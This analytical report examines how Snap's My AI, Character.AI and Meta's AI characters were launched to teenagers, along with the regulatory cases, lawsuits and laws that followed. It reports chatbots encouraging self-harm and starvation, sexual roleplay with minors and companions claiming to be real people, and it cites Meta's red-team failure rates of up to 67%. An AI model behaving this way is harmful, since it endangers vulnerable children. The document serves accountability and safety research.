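Snap said the four "high" ratings were a clerical error. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that those at meetings on 22 to 24 February had judged the remaining risk to teenagers to be medium, that somebody had recorded it wrongly and that nobody had noticed as the mistake passed from one version to the next. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account and that such an important error had been repeated in a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous", but it accepted the explanation. It therefore found that Snap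 had not broken the duty to consult.

The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 because Snap had by then produced the proper assessment that the ICO had proposed to order. The closing decision found that Snap complied with Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023". It made no final finding that earlier versions of the assessment had broken the law, so the criticisms in the preliminary notice remain provisional. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Insights from the ICO's Snap decision on GenAI enforcement*, read the outcome as the regulator keeping its promise to be "pro-innovation". The ICO presented it as a warning, and in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) it told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

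The case improved Snap's safeguards, but the improvements came almost nine months after the first release, and My AI stayed available in Britain throughout. The ICO reviewed Snap's reasoning more than the chatbot's behaviour. It said several times that it was not endorsing Snap's conclusions, and its published reasons do not rely on tests of how My AI answered teenagers. A company could meet this standard with a thorough document about a chatbot that still gave bad advice. An impact assessment would be much stronger evidence of safety if it had to include results from tests that used prompts written in a minor's voice.

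### The American cases

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into My AI after checking whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. On 16 January 2025, the FTC announced in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the chatbot's alleged harms to young users. The FTC said it had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to. That is the threshold for bringing a case, not a finding that Snap broke the law.

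Three commissioners voted to issue the statement and two were absent. One of the absent commissioners called the meeting that approved the referral "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025). He also thought the complaint violated the constitutional protection of free speech, and he was about to become head of the agency, according to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*. No resulting Justice Department case has come to light.

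Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025. States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) reported the complaint's allegation that senior engineering managers had called the My AI rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. If the allegation is accurate, Snap's own managers had identified a risk in the launch itself. The complaint also quotes employees warning that the chatbot could be tricked into saying just about anything, but Snap had told the public the same in its launch post. State investigators say My AI advised a test account registered to a 15-year-old on how to flirt with a teacher.

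Snap says it built in privacy and safety features from the start and has added protections to My AI since launch. It accuses Utah of using the state's lawsuit to impose age checks after a court blocked a state law that required them. Snap challenged Utah's enforcement on free-speech grounds in a federal lawsuit, which a judge dismissed on 24 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reports that the judge declined to interfere with the pending state case. MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) adds that she found no bad faith in Utah's suit. She did not decide whether Utah's claims about My AI are true.

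West Virginia filed its own suit on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the state alleges that Snap released My AI to all users after only a short period of testing, and that the earlier release to subscribers had included thousands of teenagers. The British figures make the allegation about teenagers plausible, but the state has not yet proved its claims in court.

### Wider duties in Britain, the EU and Australia

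When Snap launched My AI, the broader laws on children's online safety did not yet apply to the company. The European Commission designated Snapchat as a very large platform under the EU's Digital Services Act on 25 April 2023, six days after the general release, and Britain's Online Safety Act became law that October. These laws address harm to children directly, whereas the impact assessment covers only harm that arises from the handling of data. Under these laws, as under California's Adam's Law, the company carries out the assessment itself.

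| Law | What triggers the duty | Who sees the result | Can it stop a launch? | Which chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, children's risk assessment | A significant change to a service that children are likely to use | Ofcom on request; services in the Act's top category must send a copy | No approval needed; Ofcom can fine the company and ask a court to restrict the service | Those on services where users share content, and those that work as search engines |
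| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | A new function likely to have a critical impact on risk; also once a year | The Commission and national regulators on request; the public later | No approval needed; the Commission can order urgent interim measures | Those inside designated platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Offering or using a system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age | Nobody, because the ban requires no assessment | Yes, if the system falls under the ban | Any AI system on the EU market |
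| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Offering a companion chatbot that could produce restricted material for minors | The eSafety Commissioner on request | No approval needed; high-risk chatbots need age checks | Companion chatbots, including those inside other services |

The British duty has the broadest trigger. A company must make a new assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation" and consider children in different age groups separately. Ofcom's codes also call for a named person to be accountable for children's safety. Adding My AI would almost certainly count as a significant change. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for content that users share with one another, so it is less clear how far the duty covers a company's own chatbot replying privately to one user.

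Ofcom has said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its user, does not search several websites or databases and cannot produce pornography. That description fits many companion apps. In February 2026 the government announced plans to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change would not by itself require a children's risk assessment, even though much of what can harm a lonely 14-year-old is legal.

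In the EU, the assessment under Article 34 must cover risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and the company must carry it out before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission said TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing the risks, and threatened to suspend it. TikTok paused the scheme within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before adding its functions to the platform.

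Article 34 would not cover a new companion app with a million teenage users because it would be too small. Even a large service has no duty under the article until four months after the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

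The AI Act applies to smaller companies, but only in serious cases. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way that materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might cover a companion chatbot designed to use threats of self-harm to keep a child talking, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm. Article 9 also requires providers of "high-risk" systems to consider effects on people under 18. High-risk uses include marking pupils' work, but not ordinary companion chatbots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these high-risk duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026.

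Of these rules, only Australia's codes were written specifically with AI companions in mind. Industry bodies drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered them and can enforce them with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Since 9 March 2026, companies have had to protect minors from chatbots that produce sexually explicit material or material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. A company offering a companion chatbot has to assess how likely the chatbot is to produce such material, and the result determines whether the company must check users' ages or can rely on other safeguards. The codes' coverage of general assistants is less clear because it depends on each assistant's features and what it can produce. Because the codes focus on harmful material, a companion that never produces any could make a teenager dependent on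 it without breaching them.

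## Character.AI: an app open to teenagers first and restricted later

Character Technologies opened its companion chatbot, Character.AI, to users as young as 13 in September 2022 and stopped under-18s from chatting freely with it in November 2025. Snap at least wrote down the risks to teenagers before it launched My AI, but no such assessment of Character.AI appears to have become public. Character Technologies added the app's main protections for minors only as families began to sue. Because those protections were voluntary, their future became uncertain when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put the app up for sale.

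### What Google held back

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built chatbots at Google before they founded Character Technologies in 2021. De Freitas helped create Meena. Google described it publicly in January 2020 but said it was not offering a public demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. Both men later worked on its successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had repeatedly rejected their efforts to get the chatbot to the public, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

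The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from the state's lawsuit against the company and both founders, makes a stronger claim. It alleges that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release" and that Shazeer publicly acknowledged this. Shazeer's words were milder in the interview it quotes, from April 2023. Asked why Google had not released LaMDA, he said that large companies have "concerns around launching products that can say anything" and weigh the risk against the possible gain. He said a startup could move faster and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". The interview shows that he knew of Google's caution and saw speed as a reason to leave, but not that he expected the product to hurt children.

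Kentucky also gets the order of events wrong. It alleges that Google decided against releasing LaMDA after one of its engineers claimed in June 2022 that the model was sentient, and that the founders left Google despite knowing this. But they had started their company in 2021, so the episode could have influenced only their decision to launch in September 2022.

Google itself moved in smaller steps. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app limited to a few set activities. When it released a general chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, it admitted only adults, through a waiting list. Google may have been protecting its reputation as well as its users, but its approach kept minors out of the early stages.

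### An open launch

Character.AI launched on the web on 16 September 2022 and as a phone app on 23 May 2023. Users create a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and the model predicts what that character would say next. Other users can also talk to the character. By August 2025 the app reportedly had more than 100 million characters. Most of them did not exist before launch, and testing them all would take 27 years at 10,000 a day. The operator of such an app therefore has to test whether its model and filters still work when users write characters designed to defeat them.

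Little is known about what Character Technologies tested. It told users that everything the characters said was made up, but it appears to have published no test results at launch. Kentucky calls the launch an "uncontrolled experiment" and alleges that the founders had not finished the safety work described in a February 2022 paper they co-wrote on LaMDA. Unfinished research at Google does not prove that the new company skipped tests of its own model. Shazeer's remarks in January 2023 are more informative. He compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want".

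Character.AI's terms set the minimum age at 13 in the United States. Megan Garcia, whose son had died, alleged in a lawsuit that the company rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and over until mid-2024. Apple's store then listed it as 17+, but the terms still admitted 13-year-olds, so a parent who checked the store would have seen a different age limit from a teenager who checked the terms.

Until late 2025 the company relied on the birth date each user entered. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general said in a filing that the company's records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million, or about 10%, had a declared age under 18. One person can have several accounts, and minors who entered an adult's birth date are counted as adults.

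### Safeguards in date order

Two children whose families later sued died before the company introduced the protections listed below. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued on 22 October 2024, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her son into a dependent and sexualised relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

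According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell's parents noticed him becoming withdrawn within a month or two of starting to use the app, but they had never heard of this kind of chatbot. The company had records of the conversations that could have explained the change. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Juliana had told chatbots 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help.

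| Date | What came before | New protection | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Stricter filters for minors, a crisis helpline notice and a reminder after an hour's use | Users still declared their own ages |
| December 2024 | A lawsuit by two families in Texas | A separate model for teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic content | Teenagers who gave an adult's birth date did not get it |
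| March 2025 | An investigation by Texas | A weekly report to parents on time spent and most-used characters | The teenager had to invite the parent, who saw no conversations |
| October and November 2025 | Lawsuits by three more families and a warning from 44 attorneys general | An end to open-ended chat for minors, and new age checks | Minors could still use Stories, a guided fiction feature |

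The timing suggests, but does not prove, that outside pressure drove these changes. The company announced the October 2024 measures within a day of Garcia's lawsuit, so it had probably been working on them already. The pressure kept growing. The Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into Character.AI and 14 other companies in the same week as the second lawsuit. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that was advising the plaintiffs, welcomed the investigation. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told Character Technologies and other AI companies that they would use "every facet" of their authority to protect children, in a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025).

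The separate model was the most substantial change before the ban on open-ended chat, because it affected what a teenager could receive in every conversation. In April 2025, four months after the company introduced the model, Common Sense Media reported that teenagers could still easily get sexual roleplay and dangerous advice, particularly in voice calls. Kentucky also cites a journalist's test in which a character promoted extreme dieting to an account registered to a 16-year-old, so false birth dates cannot explain every failure.

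The parental reports provided information that Sewell's parents had lacked, but only if the child chose to share it. A report that a child had spent 20 hours with one character might have prompted a useful conversation, but it would not have shown that the child was discussing suicide.

### A withdrawal in stages

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s in late November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit. The company cited questions from regulators, safety experts and parents, but no failed test or stopping rule of its own. It described the steps as "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

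Character.AI withdrew access in stages, like a staged rollout in reverse, but it lowered the limit for all teenagers at the same time instead of removing one group after another. A teenager who chatted for four hours a day immediately lost two of them, while one who chatted for 20 minutes would have noticed no change until the limit fell below 20 minutes. The heaviest users therefore had the most gradual exit, which makes sense if heavy use is a sign of attachment. But the process took less than four weeks, and the limits applied regardless of whether a conversation was about homework or suicide.

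Some teenagers were upset. The Wall Street Journal reported tearful goodbyes to characters, and Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia, said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of cutting off young people who had become dependent. Adults reacted similarly in 2023 when Replika, another companion app, suddenly removed erotic roleplay, and many users described their loss as grief. These accounts do not show how common such distress was or how long it lasted. No published study appears to have followed Character.AI's teenagers through the change, so nobody can say whether the shrinking limits helped.

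A longer withdrawal might have been gentler, but it would have kept teenagers for longer on a feature the company had decided they should not have. The company could have eased this conflict by, for example, stopping romantic and sexual roleplay for minors immediately, while giving those who used the app for long periods each day more time before they lost access and contact with a trained person.

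The withdrawal also gave teenagers who were attached to their characters a reason to lie about their age. Those who had registered honestly lost their characters, while those who had claimed to be adults kept theirs unless the new age checks identified them as minors. A teenager could also open a new account with a false birth date and end up on the adult version. Kentucky notes that researchers for *60 Minutes* got in with a false age after the company announced the changes. The broadcast does not show how many teenagers did the same.

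### The product ruling and the settlements

Garcia's lawsuit produced an early ruling on whether an operator can be liable for a chatbot's design. American product liability law lets people sue over a defective product, sometimes without proving that its maker was careless. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and having no way to exclude indecent content. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In June the company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a constitutional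 right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

On this reasoning, an operator can be sued over some of its main choices before launch, such as how to check ages and what to filter, because they are product design. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Her ruling also does not bind other courts.

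In January 2026, before a jury could decide those questions, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, settled her case and those of other families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. The settlements spared the families a trial but left the public without the evidence about testing and internal warnings that a trial might have produced. In June, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI, and a jury may yet decide similar questions in those cases.

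### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky filed its case on 8 January 2026 with many passages blacked out, and an unredacted version on 7 October. The state alleges that Character.AI is a defective product and that the company misled the public about its safety. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the newly visible passages. The state alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in conversations in 2025.

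If the dates are right, the chatbots were still producing such replies after Garcia had sued and the company had introduced its model for teenagers. The state alleges that some of the users were children but does not give everyone's age, so it is unclear from the examples whether the model for teenagers failed or the users were on the adult version.

In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a chatbot had become hostile and urged the user to commit suicide. This example is also an internal risk finding, because the report went to the company itself. The public account does not include who read the email or what they did about it, which would be more useful for judging the company's governance than the chatbot's reply is.

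Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment, but it has said it prioritises users' safety. Google said it had played no role in developing Character.AI's products. It licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders in 2024, almost two years after the launch. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) describes trying and failing to reproduce the alleged behaviour in October 2026. The company may have fixed it, but a few attempts by one journalist are weak evidence of that.

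### Bankruptcy and the limits of a voluntary safeguard

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company blamed high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court about the sale of the business. Several states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but had not reached an agreement before it filed.

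The states pointed out that the ban on open-ended chat applied only to users the company had identified as minors, and did not cover Stories. They also wrote that it was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the same warning. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, counts nine conditions that the states set for any buyer, including restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and age checks that do not rely only on declared birth dates.

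On 5 November the company filed a 48-page template contract for buyers of the app that included none of those nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November a company called Smirks and Pangs signed an agreement under which promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting that the company had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

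Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is to pay a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December.

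The company says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to Smirks and Pangs. This answers part of the states' concern about privacy. But the accounts of minors who claimed to be adults would presumably transfer with the rest, because the company does not know they belong to minors. The sale also includes the AI models, and *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that the court should first establish whether the company built them with data it had no right to use.

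Leaving out minors' old accounts also does not stop the new owner from admitting minors again. The announcement says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed" to high safety standards but mentions no binding duty to keep the ban. The new owner would have a commercial reason to lift the ban, since the app it paid for used to have millions of accounts registered to minors.

Bankruptcy also weakens the threat of liability. People with injury claims usually have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors, and buyers in a bankruptcy sale often take the assets free of earlier claims. A company close to running out of money therefore has less to lose from a future lawsuit, just when it may be most tempted to win back users by relaxing its restrictions.

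The voluntary ban still had advantages. The company put it in place within four weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and went further than California's SB 243, which does not forbid open-ended chat with minors. Consumer protection law also makes a voluntary policy partly enforceable, because a state can sue a company that advertises a safeguard it does not apply. But that law generally does not stop a company from openly dropping the safeguard.

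For the ban to last, someone other than the company must be able to enforce it. A settlement with the states could have given them that power, but the negotiations failed. The judge could still make the ban a condition of the sale. Otherwise, where state law allows, the new owner could reopen unrestricted chat to 13-year-olds by changing its own policy.

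## Meta's AI characters: staff warnings, test results and the decision to launch

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began releasing AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) in early 2024 and let teenagers use them. Character Technologies' discussions before its launch remain largely private, but a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general forced Meta to hand over some of its emails and messages, which became public on 26 January 2026. Child-safety staff objected to parts of the plan in these messages, and employees told one another that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had refused to let parents switch the chatbots off. Meta says the same documents show that he set limits for younger users.

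When New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, before the company released its AI characters, it originally accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. The state was still collecting documents in August 2025, as Axios (2025) reported, after that stage had ended in the large cases against Meta in California. It could therefore ask about the newer product, and the staff warnings might never have come out if the case had moved faster. Meta resisted, arguing that the chatbot records were irrelevant and fell outside an earlier court order, according to Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*.

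### Warnings and decisions in early 2024

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child-safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to create and market under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because they sexualise minors. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes this exchange and later messages about other safeguards.

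| Safeguard | What safety staff wanted | Decision attributed to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping adults from creating romantic characters under 18 | Sinha and Davis wanted to block them | He agreed, according to an employee's message of February 2024 |
| Limiting sexual conversations with minors | Some staff objected to building companions for romantic and sexual interaction | Block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, according to the same message |
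| Letting parents switch the chatbots off | Staff "pushed hard" for this | He refused, according to messages between two employees in March 2024 |

A summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024 gives some of the reasoning. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. The last point applies only to adults and the others are general, so the summary does not establish that he loosened a rule for minors.

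Zuckerberg wrote none of the papers in the state's filing, and the evidence of his role is most indirect on parental controls. One employee told another that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had turned the request down, "stating Mark decision". The leaders may have reported his decision accurately or used his name to end an argument. Either way, the staff who wanted the control believed the matter was closed. Meta did not announce a way for parents to block the characters until October 2025, 19 months later.

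The state says the papers show that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to set reasonable limits. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said even the papers it selected show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create romantic characters under 18.

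The papers support Meta on both of those points. But a block on "explicit" conversations for "at least younger teens" still allows 13-year-olds to have romantic conversations, and might allow 17-year-olds to have explicit ones. In March 2024 employees were still working on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be available to users under 18.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise and feared that sexual interaction could become teenagers' main use of them. Meta could have checked part of this prediction by releasing the characters to adults first and measuring what share of conversations turned romantic. A high share would have been a reason to keep teenagers out until Meta had dealt with the problem.

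In July 2024 Meta opened AI Studio, a tool that lets users create their own characters. In April 2025, 14 months after the message describing the limits Zuckerberg had reportedly set, The Wall Street Journal found that, despite those limits, Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual roleplay with minors. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for young users, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

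If Meta's account of the February 2024 decision is right, something went wrong between the decision and the release. Either nobody properly tested whether the chatbots kept to the limits, or somebody did and the results did not stop the release. The evidence that best supports Meta's chief executive therefore does little to show that the company's launch process worked.

### The content rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots described it as "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The guidelines also allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness, according to Fortune (2025). Meta told Reuters that these passages were an error and that it was changing its policies. It told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. A representative told Engadget that the passages were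 hypotheticals, not actual policy.

People who train and grade a chatbot may use the hypothetical examples in its content rules to decide where a general rule stops. A rule against sexualising minors, for instance, does not specify whether a romantic character may compliment a 14-year-old's looks, but an example can make that clear. Graders who followed Meta's examples would have passed replies that most parents would consider serious failures. A larger test would not have exposed the problem, because the graders would still have applied the wrong rule.

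The passages are also consistent with the decision reported from February 2024, which would have blocked explicit conversations, but not romantic ones, for younger teenagers. This is a reason to doubt that the passages were only a drafting mistake, but it is not conclusive, because a wrong entry can pass several reviews, as Snap said its rating of the risk to teenagers did.

A launch review should therefore cover the examples in the content rules as well as the test scores. Someone who does not work on the product should read the examples, preferably someone who knows how children behave. This would take an afternoon, and such a reader would very likely have noticed the sentence about romantic conversations.

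### The red-team study of June 2025

At the trial in February 2026, the state presented an internal Meta red-teaming study dated 6 June 2025. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, discussed the results as the state's expert witness, and Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported them.

| Subject of the prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
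| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

McCoy said that a company should run such tests before it releases a product to the public. Meta says that it did and that, because of the results, it never launched this product. If that is true, the launch review worked as it should, since staff found serious faults and kept the product from the public. But Meta has an obvious interest in this account. A dated record of the review, with the names of those who refused the release and their reasons, would be much better evidence than a statement made after the figures came out in court.

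The study tested an unreleased product, not AI Studio, which had been open to the public for almost a year. Axios corrected its headline to say that the product was unreleased. But NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* says only that "its AI chatbots" broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, so a reader could easily conclude that teenagers had been using a product that failed at that rate.

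The figures raise the question of what Meta knew about the characters it had released. If its staff could run this test in 2025, they could have run a similar one before the 2024 launch, but no comparable results for those characters are publicly known.

Common Sense Media, an outside group, tested Meta AI's companions and published its findings in August 2025, when Meta AI was open to users as young as 13. It reported that the companions joined in discussions of self-harm and other dangerous activities, ignored requests for support and claimed to be real people (Common Sense Media, 2025). It recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. These findings do not show whether the released companions were better or worse than the product Meta says it held back, because the two products were tested with different methods.

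### What a 67% failure rate means

Red-team prompts, like the hard cases behind OpenAI's scores for users under 18, are meant to make a chatbot fail, so a 66.8% failure rate does not mean that two-thirds of ordinary conversations would go wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 included a prompt like those in Meta's test, there would be about 67 failures per million conversations.

The rate is more informative about a user who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 66.8% chance of success, a teenager who tried three times would get a prohibited reply 96% of the time. At the rate for suicide and self-harm, the figure would be 91%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because a chatbot that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse a similar one. Still, safeguards this weak would delay a determined teenager by only a minute or two. Keeping the chance of at least one failure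 in ten independent attempts below 5% would require a failure rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

Sampling error is very unlikely to change this conclusion. Even if Meta had used only 100 independent prompts about child sexual exploitation, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, leaving the true failure rate well above half. But a single rate can count an ill-judged remark the same as detailed encouragement of a crime, so launch reviewers also need to know how many failures were of the most serious kind.

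The failure rate also depends on which content rules the graders used. Meta's staff ran this study two months before Reuters reported on the passages about children in Meta's content rules. If the graders used the rules with those passages, they would have counted a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and the true rate of unsuitable replies would be higher than the study found.

Some of the hostile prompts a red team tries are ordinary use when the users are teenagers, who like to find out what a chatbot will say. A company might object that such prompts are artificial, but Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who presided over the New Mexico case, was unsympathetic to a similar argument from Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) notes that Meta spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round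 its age checks and safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they and other users did not use chatbots as instructed. The judge found it "reasonably expected" that people would use the chatbots maliciously or mischievously.

### Who controls what the company learns

Lawyers can influence which risks a company studies and what its researchers write down. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, says the company's legal team interfered with its research on young people's safety. In September 2025, he made similar claims to a US Senate subcommittee about research on virtual reality. New Mexico wanted his testimony, but Meta declined to consent to a subpoena, according to Business Insider. The company denied the broader allegations and argued that his testimony was irrelevant. The judge made no finding about whether the lawyers had interfered.

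Some legal limits on research with children are appropriate. Biedscheid accepted that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act makes it harder for Meta to train software to recognise younger users' ages. A lawyer who tells researchers not to record young children's ages may be following that law, but the instruction also keeps the company from learning information that could create further duties.

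Knowing what the lawyers changed would therefore be more useful than knowing how often they were involved. Their edits can protect a child by removing the child's name from a report, or protect the company by removing the finding. An operator could show which kind of edit was made by keeping the researchers' original version, recording each change and the reason for it, and letting the people who approve the launch read the original.

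A risk review can also lose information when software does most of it. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product changes for risks to privacy and society. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the conditions the team had to meet. NPR said internal documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues.

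Meta's reply is reasonable if the sorting works, because reviewers who no longer have to approve hundreds of minor changes have more time for the dangerous ones. But a product team with a deadline supplies the answers that determine whether an expert reviews its work. The team might describe a romantic persona as a small addition to an already approved chatbot.

Automation is also less suited to some kinds of objection. In January 2024 Sinha argued that a product was indefensible, which is a judgement about whether to build it at all. A questionnaire about data and features might never prompt that thought. An operator could reduce the risk by having a person review every change that affects how a chatbot treats minors, and by having experts recheck a random sample of automated approvals. If the experts found even a few serious risks that the software had let through, the company would know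 its questionnaire was failing.

### Whether lawsuits discourage testing

New Mexico's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own research about social media. In closing arguments, Linda Singer told jurors that an internal study had found problematic use among one in three teenagers and that Meta had not disclosed it (Lee, 2026, *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms*). Biedscheid drew on similar material, citing a 2019 document in which teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers, and a 2022 presentation in which 18.3% of teenage users showed signs of problematic use over a week.

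Critics of this use of evidence fear that companies will avoid carrying out studies that a lawyer could later read to a jury. Evidence of what a company knew can also increase the amount it has to pay. New Mexico's public nuisance statute applies only to those who act "knowingly", and the state needed to show wilful violations of its consumer protection law to obtain penalties of up to $5,000 each. Those penalties came to $375 million, or 40% of the $942 million total.

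But ignorance would have protected Meta only partly. The judge also found a public nuisance under common law, which does not require proof that a company acted knowingly. The state also had evidence from its own investigators, who had posed as children online, and from an expert who had analysed a survey of New Mexico's pupils. The judge cited Brian Levine, an outside expert on online child exploitation, on the misuse of chatbots. Without its own research, Meta would have lost its warnings, but children could have suffered the same harm and the state could still have proved much of its case.

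The red-team study of June 2025 supports the critics better than the social media research does. By Meta's account, its staff tested a product, found serious faults and stopped it. The state still used the results at trial, and some people then attributed them to chatbots that teenagers were using. Another company might run fewer tests, or have its lawyers supervise them in the hope of keeping the results confidential.

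A simple example shows when a company gains from testing. Suppose a product has a one-in-five chance of containing a serious fault. Launching with an undiscovered fault costs the company $100 million in damages, launching with a known fault costs $150 million, and fixing the fault before launch costs $20 million. If the test itself costs almost nothing, the expected costs are:

- $20 million if the company does not test
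- $4 million if it tests and fixes what it finds
- $30 million if it tests and launches regardless

The extra damages a company faces for a known fault discourage testing only if the company would ignore the results. But the people who order a test often cannot be sure that their managers will act on it. At Meta, staff who asked for parental controls in 2024 were apparently overruled. A lawyer who expects this to happen again has a reason to advise against testing.

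The result also changes if the company is unlikely to be caught. If only one faulty launch in ten leads to damages, the expected cost of not testing falls to $2 million. Testing and fixing still costs $4 million, so the company saves money by not testing. This case may be closer to reality for chatbots, because children often tell nobody what a chatbot has said. The threat of a lawsuit is then too weak to make testing worthwhile, though it can still make a company nervous about keeping test results.

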